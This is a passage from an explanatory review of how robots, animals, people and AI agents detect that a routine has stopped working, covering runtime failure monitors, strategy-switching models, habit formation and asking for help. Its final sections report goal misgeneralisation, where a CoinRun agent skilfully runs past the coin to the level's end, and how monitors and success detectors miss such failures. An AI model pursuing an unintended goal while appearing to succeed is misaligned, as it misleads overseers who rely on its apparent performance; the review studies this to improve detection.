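Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. They compared several error scores that measure how unusual the robot's observations or planned movements are. In their most consistent score, a neural network learns to turn normal observations into something close to random noise of a standard size, and unusual observations produce larger outputs. Another score uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to copy its output on normal data. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

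The researchers tested the monitor on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they moved a camera by 10 centimetres in simulation, and on the real robot they crumpled the towel, added a spatula or used a green towel. With the best score for each setting, which a designer would not know in advance, the monitor's balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 per cent. With the fastest scores, the monitor usually raised an alarm before a successful run would have ended, early enough to save some time.

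When Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold from a real robot's runs under ordinary conditions, some scores flagged nearly every run under changed conditions, including successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but a robot encountering a green towel for the first time has no such runs. The researchers add that many of the successful runs under the new conditions were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been more justified than they seem.

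*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to reduce such false alarms by requiring two warnings at once. It checks whether recent observations are unusual and whether the policy's choice of movement is uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible movements for the same observation and calculates their entropy, which is low when the movements form a few tight clusters and high when they scatter without a clear pattern. Variance would be misleading because a robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two tight clusters, which have a high variance even though either movement would work.

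In three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER detected 91 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs, a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent. The best earlier method, Xu and colleagues' noise-based score, reached 69 per cent. On average, FIPER raised its alarm 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed for the task. When either warning alone could trigger an alarm, FIPER detected every failure but raised false alarms in 95 per cent of successful runs.

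Leaving 65 per cent of successes alone still means many interruptions. If a robot succeeded on 900 runs out of 1,000 and these rates held, there would be 315 false alarms and 91 correct ones, so more than three in four alarms would be false. A stricter threshold left 84 per cent of successes alone but caught only 72 per cent of failures, and its alarms came later, at 47 per cent of the allowed time. The guarantee on false alarms applies to this stricter threshold, not to the one used for the headline result. It also covers only successes under ordinary conditions, while the tests included changed conditions. For every method, the researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that gave the best overall results on these same tasks, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

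Römer and colleagues also tested how a monitor should combine scores over time. Adding up all the scores since the start of the run made alarms very late. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so their totals are higher partly because they contain more steps. Using only the latest score let isolated odd observations trigger alarms in most successful runs. A sum over a short window of recent steps worked best. A CUSUM partly avoids the problem with the full sum because it subtracts an allowance at each step, but nobody in these experiments compared it directly with the window.

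A monitor that flags everything unfamiliar works poorly for a robot that people expect to do new tasks. Vision-language-action models are general-purpose policies that follow written instructions. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed on 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks from their training but on only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones. A monitor has to identify which new tasks are going badly.

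The monitor in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal activity, taken from the last layer before the movement output. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, converts this activity into a failure score. The researchers kept some tasks out of its training, including three of the ten in one simulated test set. Averaged over four combinations of policy and test set, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.78 on these unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative and 0.71 for Xu and colleagues' noise-based score. With one of the policies, however, simpler measures of how much the policy's movements varied did slightly better.

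This suggests that a policy's internal activity contains information about whether a task is going well, even though its output is only a movement. However, the monitor is only slightly better than the best alternative, and it needs examples of failure. Those can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a real robot, which is why FAIL-Detect and FIPER do not use them.

A robot can also use a large model that understands images to judge whether an unusual situation is harmless. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes a system that consults such a model only when a detector that needs less computation has found something unfamiliar. This system needs no examples of failure and saves computation, but the robot still has to run the large model in the middle of a task. *RAFAIL* instead uses the large model beforehand to identify and weight the relationships that matter for the task, so that the checks during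 the task need little computation.

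## What should happen after a mismatch is detected?

A robot that stops because of an unfamiliar green towel still has a spill to clean up. It could keep its current policy and learn faster from each outcome, or plan a new sequence of movements. It could also return to a strategy that worked in an earlier situation, build a new one, or stay where it is and ask a person for help. The best response depends on what the robot already knows and how serious a mistake would be.

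| Response | What the agent needs | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Learn faster | Frequent feedback, and mistakes it can afford | The old policy is nearly right |
| Plan | An accurate model and time to use it | The goal or route has changed, but the agent knows how the world works |
| Retrieve an older strategy | Stored strategies and evidence about which one fits | Situations recur |
| Create a new strategy | Room to experiment and a way to discard failures | The situation is new |
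| Stop and ask for help | A safe way to stop, and someone who knows the answer | Mistakes are costly or permanent |

A driver whose usual road has slowly become busier only needs to correct their estimate of its value, but if the road is closed, they have to plan a detour. If the same road floods every winter, the quickest response is to reuse last winter's detour.

Learning faster has a drawback because new learning gradually overwrites the old. According to *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, this does great harm if the old situation returns, but little otherwise. An agent can avoid the problem by storing its old strategy and starting another, but then it has to decide when a situation is different enough to need a new strategy.

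### When people give up a strategy

*Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* (Collins and Koechlin, 2012) proposes a model of how people decide what to do after a mismatch. In one example, a lottery-ticket seller's pitch works for a while and then fails. The seller can adjust the pitch, switch to one that worked before or invent another.

In the model, a strategy consists of values for each response, predictions of what each response will lead to, and a record of the cues that accompany the strategy. A person monitors a few strategies at once, but only one of them controls behaviour. Each strategy has a reliability, which here means the probability that it fits the current situation. (In Lee and colleagues' rule, reliability instead summarises the recent errors of the habit system or the planner.) The model also keeps a probability that none of the monitored strategies fits. Each trial goes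 as follows:

1. Before responding, the person adjusts every reliability to allow for a change since the last trial and for any cues.
2. If a strategy has a reliability above 0.5, the person uses it. Only one strategy can pass this mark, because the reliabilities add up to 1 at most.
3. If no strategy passes, the person creates a new one by blending strategies from long-term memory. Those that match the current cues count for more, and the blend includes some randomness.
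4. After the outcome, the person updates all the reliabilities but corrects the values and predictions of the current strategy only.
5. A new strategy starts with a reliability of a third or less, so it is on trial. If it passes 0.5 before any other strategy does, the person keeps it. If an older strategy passes first, the person discards the new one and returns to the older one.

A person can monitor only a limited number of strategies at once. If keeping a new one would exceed that limit, the person stops monitoring the least recently used strategy but retains it in long-term memory.

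The current strategy therefore counts as unreliable once it is no more likely to fit than not. That alone doesn't lead to a new strategy, because the reliability of an older one may now exceed 0.5. Suppose a person is using strategy A, which has a reliability of 0.90, and monitoring strategy B, which has a reliability of 0.05. The remaining 0.05 is the probability that neither fits. Each strategy predicts success 90 per cent of the time for its own response and 10 per cent for any other. If neither fits, success and failure are equally likely. If we ignore the small allowance for change between trials, one failure with A lowers its reliability to 0.56 and raises B's to 0.28. After a second failure, A is at 0.15 and B at 0.65, so the person switches to B.

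Suppose the person also monitors C, with B and C both at 0.04 and a probability of 0.02 that none of the strategies fits. After two failures, A falls to 0.11, while B and C each rise to 0.41. None of the three passes 0.5, so the person creates a new strategy and tries it until the evidence favours one of the others. The model therefore predicts that people switch back and forth between two strategies more easily than among three, and Collins and Koechlin cite earlier experiments that found this.

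### Testing the model

In the first experiment, 22 people learned which of four buttons to press for each of three digits. The best button earned positive feedback 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. After every 36 to 54 trials, the best buttons changed without warning. In one session, each change brought a new set of digit-button pairings, while in the other the same three sets kept returning.

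After a change, people's accuracy rose from about 2 per cent to about 90 per cent within 30 trials. They improved faster when the sets returned. One success helped them respond correctly to a different digit on the next trial, which suggests they were retrieving a whole set rather than relearning each digit separately. Over both sessions they made 77 per cent of responses correctly, close to the 80 per cent the model achieves with its best settings.

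The model fitted people's choices better than three simpler models, which left out the trial period for new strategies, the creation of strategies, or the monitoring of reliability. It fitted best when it monitored three or four strategies. This limit didn't rise when another 30 people faced four recurring sets instead of three, and those people did no better than if every set had been new.

In a second experiment, with 49 people, the colour of the digits indicated which set of buttons was correct. People began to switch on the first trial after a change, before any feedback, so a cue can lead someone to retrieve a strategy without first having a disappointing outcome.

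About a third of the participants in the two experiments couldn't recall the recurring sets afterwards, and seemed to relearn them each time. In the second experiment, these participants adapted to a new set faster than those who recalled the old ones. Looking for an old strategy may slow people down when the situation is new, although that test included only one new set, which appeared twice.

Collins and Koechlin also apply the model to habits. They suggest that creating a strategy requires planning, because the person has to value each response by its predicted outcome and how much that outcome is worth now. Carrying out the strategy then relies on model-free learning. On this view, a person switches from habit to planning when the habit's predictions fail, without needing to compare the habit's reliability with a planner's.

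This comes close to the proposal that errors end habits, but the experiments did not test it. They never changed what an outcome was worth, and no one practised a set of buttons for more than 54 trials in a row. The model also doesn't easily fit the results of the devaluation test. Collins and Koechlin argue that withholding outcomes makes the current strategy unreliable, which should lead the animal to build a new one that takes the devaluation into account. But heavily trained rats keep pressing even though they also receive no pellets. Most presses earn nothing on the usual schedules, so the rats may need a long run of failures before the old strategy becomes unreliable.

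### Tracking strategies in the brain

Donoso, Collins and Koechlin looked for these calculations with brain scans in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex* (2014). According to Inserm's *How does the brain adapt to different situations* (2014), 40 people aged 18 to 26 did a task inspired by the board game Mastermind, in which players work out a hidden combination. The combination could change without the participants' knowledge.

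Donoso and colleagues found two sets of regions that matched parts of the model. One runs from the lower to the upper part of the inner prefrontal cortex, and its activity reflected whether the current strategy was still reliable. The other runs from the front tip of the brain to the outer prefrontal cortex, and its activity reflected the reliability of two or three alternatives. Together with the striatum, these regions seemed to determine whether new strategies were accepted or rejected.

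The scans support the model's distinction between judging the current strategy and keeping alternatives ready, but they don't show that people need these regions to switch strategies. Most of the model's finer details are still predictions. For example, *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* proposes that rodents can judge only the strategy they are using, and that the ability to monitor several at once developed in humans. If so, a rat whose habit becomes unreliable isn't monitoring any alternatives and must build its next strategy from long-term memory.

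In *Neural mechanisms resolving exploitation-exploration dilemmas in the medial prefrontal cortex*, Domenech, Rheims and Koechlin (2020) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of six people with epilepsy during a similar button-pressing task. They used the model to identify the trial on which each person gave up the old combination, usually two to eight trials after it had stopped working. Until then, about 85 per cent of responses followed the old combination. On the next trial, only about 40 per cent did, and people took about a tenth of a second longer to respond.

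Reward prediction errors were almost the same on the trial that ended a strategy as on the trial before it, but the brain responded to them differently. Normally, activity in the upper inner prefrontal cortex rose with the size of the error, as expected if the brain uses the error to correct stored values. On the trial that ended the strategy, this relationship disappeared. The brain therefore seems to use an outcome either to adjust a strategy or to abandon it, but not both.

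Activity in the lower inner prefrontal cortex also changed just before the decisive outcome appeared. Domenech and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the strategy was already close to the 0.5 mark, so the next outcome could end it. The sample was small, with six patients, and the interpretation depends on whether the model identified the right trials. But the result fits the worked examples on changepoints, where a failure matters more after two others than on its own.

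### Why old behaviour returns

Starting a new strategy leaves the old one in memory. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) uses a similar idea to explain why an animal's fear of a tone can return after it seems to have gone. It proposes that animals sort their experiences by latent causes, which are hidden situations they infer from what they observe. When an experience fits an existing cause, the animal updates its memory of that cause, but when the fit is bad enough, it infers a new cause and starts a new memory.

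Before the animal takes the latest observation into account, the probabilities are

P(existing cause) = N / (T + α)

P(new cause) = α / (T + α)

N is the number of earlier experiences that the animal has assigned to the existing cause, T is the total number, and α controls how readily it infers new causes. Causes that have explained many experiences are therefore more likely to explain the next one. The animal then combines these probabilities with how well each cause predicts what it observes.

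Suppose a rat has heard a tone 20 times in one box, each time followed by a shock, and has assigned all 20 experiences to one cause. With α at 1, the probability that the next experience has a new cause is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Then the tone sounds without a shock. In a simple version of the calculation, the probability of no shock is 1 in 22 under the old cause and 1 in 2 under a new one, so the probability of a new cause rises to 35 per cent. If the tone also sounds in a different box, which is equally unlikely under the old cause, the probability of a new cause rises to 86 per cent.

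If the rat infers a new cause, it learns that the tone is harmless in the new situation, but its memory of the shocks doesn't weaken. When it returns to the first box, the old cause becomes more likely again and the fear comes back. A large error can therefore protect an old memory by leading the animal to form a new one.

This suggests that the best way to change an old memory may be to keep each error small. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), Gershman, Jones and colleagues gave some rats fewer and fewer shocks, and stopped the shocks abruptly for others. Fear later returned less in the first group.

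These experiments concern fear of a tone, so applying the theory to habits is an extrapolation. But the theory could explain why Steinfeld and Bouton's rats stopped pressing a lever in one box and then resumed the habit in another. If the rats inferred that the two boxes were different situations, they would have learned little about the original lever from the missing food. Someone who drops a habit on holiday may likewise resume it at home.

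### A library of models

A machine can avoid relearning in the same way. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (Da Silva et al., 2006) describes a program that keeps several models of its environment, each with its own policy. Each model predicts the next state and the reward, and the program keeps a running score of how good those predictions are. It follows the best-scoring model's policy. If every score falls below a threshold, it creates a new model.

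In simulations, including one of traffic lights under changing traffic, the program did better than learners that kept a single model or a single set of values. Those learners had to start adjusting again after every change, while the program could go back to a model it had already learned.

The program creates a new model when its prediction error exceeds a fixed threshold, so the designer has to know how noisy the environment is to set it. If the threshold is too low, the program stores many models of the same situation. If it is too high, one model has to cover several situations and predicts none of them well. Retrieving a stored model also takes some experience in the new conditions, because the program can't identify the right model until the models' predictions differ.

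### Is it worth stopping the routine?

A surprise can prompt an agent to look for an alternative, but it doesn't show that the alternative is better. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed a test that compares values instead. They considered agents with routines that take many steps, such as walking to a door, and that normally choose again only when a routine ends. Under their rule, the agent interrupts a routine when

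Q(s, o) < V(s)

where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing routine o from situation s, and V(s) is the value of stopping and choosing afresh. If a courier expects another 12 minutes of travel by continuing on the current road and 9 by choosing again, the courier should leave the road, whether or not anything unexpected has happened.

This rule can't lower the agent's expected reward if the values are correct. Suppose the agent may interrupt only once and must then run every later routine to its end. Interrupting raises its expected reward from Q to V, and nothing changes if it doesn't interrupt, so having the option can't make it worse off on average. The same argument then applies to a second interruption, a third, and so on.

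In one simulation, an agent travelled to a goal using routines that each led to a landmark. The agent took 600 steps when it finished every routine. Interrupting routines let it take a more direct path and reach the goal in 474 steps, although the environment hadn't changed and nothing surprising had happened.

The value test would also detect the mistake of a driver who turns towards their old house out of habit. The familiar street is not surprising, but if the values are based on the new address, continuing along it is worth less than choosing again. A crowd beside the road might be surprising without slowing the journey, in which case the test would give no reason to change route.

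The values used in this comparison are hard to keep correct. A habit's stored values still favour the old turn, and a rat's stored value for pressing a lever stays high after the food has become repulsive. An agent comparing those values would find no reason to stop. It can correct them by planning at every step, but then it loses the main advantage of having a habit. Surprise can instead signal when to check the values, and the agent can then use the comparison to decide whether to stop.

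Errors in the values can also make the rule harmful. If the courier's alternative route takes 15 minutes rather than the estimated 9, leaving the road adds three minutes to the journey. An agent with noisy estimates may also keep switching between equally good routines, and each switch may take time that the values don't include. A designer can reduce this problem by having the agent switch only when the alternative is better by a margin.

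### Robots that combine habit and planning

*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system that shifts between stored values and planning. Four agents search a 24-by-36 grid for a radio transmitter. Each agent has a table of action values learned from reward and a planner that learns by replaying remembered moves. Another component draws the agents towards doorways, which tend to improve reception, and away from areas without GPS.

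The system counts how often each controller's prediction errors are close to zero. If n₀ of n errors have been close to zero, then

reliability = n₀(n + 1) / (n − n₀)

and the weight on planning is the planner's share of the two reliabilities. Suppose 80 of the planner's first 100 predictions were about right, and 50 of the model-free controller's. Their reliabilities are 404 and 101, so planning has a weight of 0.8. State errors lower the planner's reliability, so a failing model shifts control towards habit, as it does under Lee and colleagues' rule.

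Shan and colleagues expect this to let the agents adapt quickly, but their equations never discount old counts, so the longer an agent has trained, the less a sudden change affects it. Suppose the planner is now wrong 20 times in a row, while the model-free controller is still right half the time. If the agent had made 100 predictions before this, the weight on planning falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If it had made 10,000 with the same success rates, the weight falls only to 0.798.

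In the simulations, the full system settled on an efficient way of completing the task after about 200 episodes, sooner than versions without the planner or the component for doorways and GPS. But the designers had built knowledge of good and bad areas into the rewards, adding 8 points for reaching a doorway from an area of poor reception and subtracting 8 for entering an area without GPS. The researchers didn't compare the arbitrator with a fixed mixture of planning and habit, so its own contribution is unclear. They also didn't report how much computing time the system needed. Because they didn't change the environment after training, the results don't show whether the system helps an agent abandon a policy that has stopped working.

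*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that navigates by sight and combines habitual and goal-directed control. The robot forms one intention from habit and another from its goal, and gives more weight to the less uncertain one. For example, if the habitual intention has a variance of 1 and the goal-directed one a variance of 4, habit gets a weight of 0.8. The robot improves the goal-directed intention step by step and can save computation by stopping once the combined intention's uncertainty is low enough. An unexpected event therefore leads to more planning only if it makes the robot less certain what to do.

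Mehdi Khamassi's group has tested arbitration on a real robot as well as in simulation. In *Reducing Computational Cost During Robot Navigation and Human–Robot Interaction* (2023), Dromnelle, Khamassi and colleagues described a robot that weighs each controller's performance against the computation it needs. The researchers moved the robot's goal and changed the layout of the walls while it was learning to navigate. Planning all the time gave the best performance but needed about a thousand times as much computation as model-free control. The combined system kept performance high with much less computation than constant planning, because it used the planner when conditions changed and went back to habit once they were stable.

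This is better evidence for switching than a simulation in which nothing changes, because the robot had to recover from real changes in its task. The saving depends on how long conditions stay the same. If the goal moved every few minutes, the robot would spend most of its time planning and gain little from its habits.

### Language-model agents that revise their plans

Some agents use a language model to plan their actions in advance. Without feedback on the results, they may keep following the plan after a step has failed. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to plan a robot's actions and gave the model written feedback about whether each action had succeeded and which objects were in view. With this feedback, the robot could retry a step or change its plan, and it completed more tasks, including when people deliberately interfered with its work.

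Here, responding to a mismatch improved the outcome. But separate programs, or in some tests people, supplied the feedback, so the language model didn't have to detect failed steps from raw images. The experiment shows that replanning helps once an agent has the right information.

Agents may do better if they replan only some of the time. Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested language-model agents in Crafter, a survival game that requires long sequences of actions. Planning before every action used a lot of computation and made the agents worse at long tasks, but never planning also limited them. Constant planning may have hurt because an agent that keeps rewriting its plan never follows one long enough to finish. The researchers then trained agents to decide when to plan, and these agents reached more difficult goals. The experiment didn't isolate unexpected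 events, so it can't show whether the agents learned to plan in response to surprise or at other useful moments.

### Stopping to ask for help

Trying a new strategy is a poor choice when one mistake could be permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the long run. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and the agent can apply an answer to similar situations, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

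The agent still has to recognise when to ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren and colleagues (2023) had a language model score possible next actions for a robot. They then used conformal prediction, which other researchers use to limit false alarms, to decide which actions remained plausible. The robot acted if only one remained and asked a person to choose if there were several. For example, a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave might ask which bowl if it sees a plastic one and a metal one.

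This method lets a designer choose a success rate in advance, and the robot asks for help as often as needed to reach it. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble those the designer used to set the threshold, so it is weakest when tasks have changed, which is when the robot most needs help. Asking also works only if the robot can safely stop. A robot arm can usually wait above a table, but a drone in a strong wind has to keep flying while it waits for an answer.

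An accurate alarm doesn't necessarily improve a robot's performance. Both Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues measured how accurately and how early their monitors predicted failure, but not whether acting on the alarms led to more completed tasks. Römer and colleagues' detection rates can still give a rough idea of when an alarm would be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, their monitor would raise 406 alarms, and 91 would be correct.

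Suppose each alarm takes a minute of someone's time, and that person can prevent every failure the monitor catches. Responding to the alarms then takes 406 minutes. If each failure would take ten minutes to clean up, responding saves 910 minutes of cleanup and is worthwhile. If each would take four, it saves only 364, and it would be better to let the robot fail. The break-even point is about four and a half minutes of cleanup per failure, or about nine if the person can prevent only half of the failures caught.

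## When does mismatch detection fail?

Mismatch detection can fail when a robot's policy is wrong but everything it predicts comes true. No alarm goes off, so a person standing by to help can't intervene. Detection can also fail when a prediction error occurs but the routine continues, or when surprising events keep interrupting a policy that is still right.

### Sequences that run without checking

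Someone typing a familiar password rarely looks at the screen after each letter, so if the cursor is in the wrong box, the whole password goes there. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, proposed that habits work in much the same way, with each action in a sequence leading straight to the next, whatever the last one produced.

A rat might combine approaching the lever, pressing it and going to the food tray into one sequence. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) argue in *Hierarchical Action Control* that the rat still chooses this sequence for its overall value, even though it ignores the results of the individual steps.

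Dezfouli and Balleine tested this in 2013 with a version of the two-step task. Suppose a participant chooses A, which usually leads to the first of two slot machines, then pulls that machine's left arm and wins. On the next trial the participant chooses A again, but a rare transition leads to the second machine, producing a state prediction error halfway through the trial. A person who decides one step at a time would consider which arm of the second machine has been paying out, while a person who runs "A, then left" as a unit would pull the left arm anyway.

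People often did the second of these. After a win, those who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, whichever machine appeared. They didn't tend to do this when they changed their first choice, so they weren't simply treating the two machines as alike. They also made the second choice faster when they completed a sequence (under 379 milliseconds) than when they broke it off (over 437). The difference in speed was not significant after an unrewarded trial, so the delay from switching arms doesn't explain it.

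The sequences in this task had only two steps, and participants had seen the rare transitions many times. A less familiar event might have interrupted the sequence. Unexpected sounds can suppress movement within about 150 milliseconds, which would leave time to halt the second response.

Experiments on lever pressing in rats offer some support. In one from Ostlund's laboratory, reviewed by Balleine and Dezfouli, rats sometimes pressed the lever and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes only pressed. Devaluing the food reduced the combined sequence less than it reduced the single presses. In another study, heavily trained pressing became more sensitive to devaluation as the test without food went on. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that the sequence was breaking down. If so, the missing food affected the habit, but only after many repetitions.

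Skipping checks makes sense when they rarely change anything. Suppose checking the result of a step takes 0.06 seconds, and carrying on after a mishap wastes one second. Checking then saves time only if mishaps occur in more than 6 per cent of cases. A sequence that formed when the mishap rate was below this threshold will go on skipping checks after mishaps become common.

Many robots have the same weakness because their policies choose a block of movements at a time. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) found that longer blocks help a robot reproduce the consistency of human demonstrations but make it slower to react to unexpected states. A robot that carries out blocks of 16 movements at ten movements per second may take 1.6 seconds to respond to an obstacle that appears just after a block begins. A separate monitor can detect the obstacle sooner, but this helps only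 if the monitor can interrupt the block.

### Habits that store no value

An animal could check every step and still have a habit that reward prediction errors can't correct. In Daw and colleagues' theory, a habit contains a prediction of reward, so a disappointing outcome lowers the habit's stored value. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) returned to the older idea that a habit is a direct link from a situation to a response. In its model, the link grows stronger when the animal makes the response, whatever the outcome.

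Each response in a situation has a habit strength, H, which changes after every choice:

new H = old H + α(c − old H)

Here c is 1 for the response the animal chose and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* models the choices of mice with a rule of this form alongside an ordinary value-learning rule. The two rules have the same structure, but the value rule compares the reward with the expected reward, while the repetition rule has no reward term.

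Suppose a rat starts with a habit strength of 0 and presses a lever 200 times. With α at 0.01, the habit strength rises to 0.87. Then the lever stops producing food. After ten unrewarded presses, a stored value of 1 with a learning rate of 0.2 falls to 0.11, but the habit strength rises to 0.88 because each press strengthens the habit.

The habit weakens only when the rat does something else. If another controller makes the rat choose the same alternative response every time, and that response starts with a habit strength of 0, it takes 63 choices to become the stronger habit. A reward prediction error can therefore weaken the old habit indirectly, by changing which response the other controller selects.

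In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated this with two actions. Action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favouring A long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing B consistently. Meanwhile, the model gave the goal-directed system more weight, because the agent was now earning less than that system could earn.

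Heavily trained rats soon stop pressing a lever once it delivers devalued food. But Balleine and Dezfouli note that rats with damage to the brain circuit for goal-directed control keep pressing, even when each press brings food they refuse to eat. If reward errors corrected the habit directly, as in ordinary value learning, this damage should have much less effect. The result suggests that the goal-directed system detects the bad outcome and holds the habit back.

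People also seem to form habits through repetition alone. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made particular choices over several days of training. In one task they varied frequency separately from reward, and in another they gave no external reward. More frequent choices produced stronger habits in later tests. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* likewise reports that repetition reduced the influence of goal-directed control.

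These experiments may not have measured the same thing as a devaluation test. Nebe and colleagues found little relation between their frequency-based measure and older measures of habit, and none between any of the laboratory measures and the habits people reported in daily life. There is also a theoretical objection. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) argues that insensitivity to outcomes isn't an intrinsic feature of habits. If that is right, a rule with no reward term is incomplete.

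### A prediction error that strengthens habits

The repetition rule contains its own prediction error, c − H, which is the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted that action. This action prediction error is large when an action is unexpected and shrinks as the action becomes routine.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found evidence of such a signal in mice. Thirsty mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded to reward, as expected of a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite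 the recording site and didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

The response in the tail of the striatum seems to do more than help produce movement. It shrank as mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning angle didn't account for this. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response, as expected if the new sound didn't yet predict the turn.

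The researchers then artificially triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice. This had no immediate effect on the choice, but over the session the mice increasingly favoured the response that the stimulation had accompanied. Stimulating the same area when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The signal seems to reinforce whatever the mouse has just done in that situation.

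Repeating past actions isn't enough to learn which action is worth repeating. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, an agent with only the repetition system kept choosing at random, because it had only random choices to repeat. An agent with only reward learning learned the task, and one with both systems learned it faster. Experiments in mice showed a similar order of events. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and had a consistent effect only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

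Under the old proposal, prediction errors weaken habits, but the action prediction error builds them. If a mouse makes a familiar but mistaken response to an unfamiliar sound, the action prediction error is large and makes the mistake more likely the next time, so reward learning has to counteract it.

The researchers' model of the dopamine signal makes such a habit even more persistent. It sets negative errors to zero because the researchers never saw dopamine in the tail dip when a mouse moved. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, choosing a new response weakens the old one. Without negative errors, the old response keeps its strength and the new one can at most match it. The researchers say this simplification doesn't alter the general properties of their model, but it affects how completely a habit can fade.

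These experiments show that a signal that doesn't depend on reward can reinforce a response. They didn't include devaluing the water, so they don't show whether the mice would have kept responding for water they no longer wanted. According to Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don't Feel Rewarding?*, the team is still testing whether blocking the signal prevents habits from forming. The article also suggests that replacing a habit may work better than suppressing it, as a repetition-based rule would predict.

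### When only the goal changes

An outcome can lose its value while the way to obtain it stays the same. When a rat acquires an aversion to its usual pellets, the lever still produces them at the same rate, so a perfect model of the box would correctly predict every event in the next session. The illness surprised the rat, but that surprise was about the pellets and occurred away from the lever. A reward prediction error will appear only when the rat eats a pellet it has earned, which never happens in the usual test.

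A machine's habit may become wrong without producing a prediction error. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward whenever a scanner at dock A registers a parcel, and the manager decides that parcels should now go to dock B. Unless someone also changes the reward, the robot delivers to dock A, the scanner registers the parcel, and the reward arrives as predicted. The robot's state prediction error and reward prediction error are both zero, although every parcel goes to the wrong dock. The robot needs information about what the manager wants, which better sensors or a more accurate model of the warehouse wouldn't provide.

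### The coin at the end of the level

The wrong goal can also be present from the start and stay hidden until conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it ran and jumped past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

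In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In one case, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, and nothing in the agent's experience favoured the first. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

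A monitor that checks the agent's predictions about movement would probably miss this failure, because the agent jumps, lands and falls just as it did in training, and a coin halfway along the level stays still. The coin's position is unusual, so a detector that compares whole images with the training data might flag it. But the same detector might respond just as strongly to a new background that makes no difference.

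Predicting reward would reveal the failure, but only after the agent has run past the coin. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and the agent has learned to expect a reward of 1 at the end of the level. When it gets there and receives nothing, its reward prediction error is −1. Until that last step, the expected reward rises as usual, so the agent appears to be doing well.

After deployment there may be no reward to compare with the prediction. The designer can instead train a separate detector to recognise success, for example by learning what the screen looks like when the agent gets the coin. But if all its training images come from the original levels, where getting the coin coincides with reaching the end, the detector may learn that success means reaching the end. It would then classify the agent's mistake as a success.

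Several detectors could help if they learned to associate success with different things. One might associate it with the coin and another with the end of the level, so they would disagree when the coin was somewhere else. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) encourages such differences by training several classifiers to agree on labelled examples but make different predictions on unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples have to include cases that separate the possible explanations, so someone must already have images of levels where the coin isn't at the end.

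*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the CoinRun agent could recognise when it needed help. Asking for help improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal activity, it tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this activity didn't represent the coin at all, in which case the agent couldn't have become uncertain about it.

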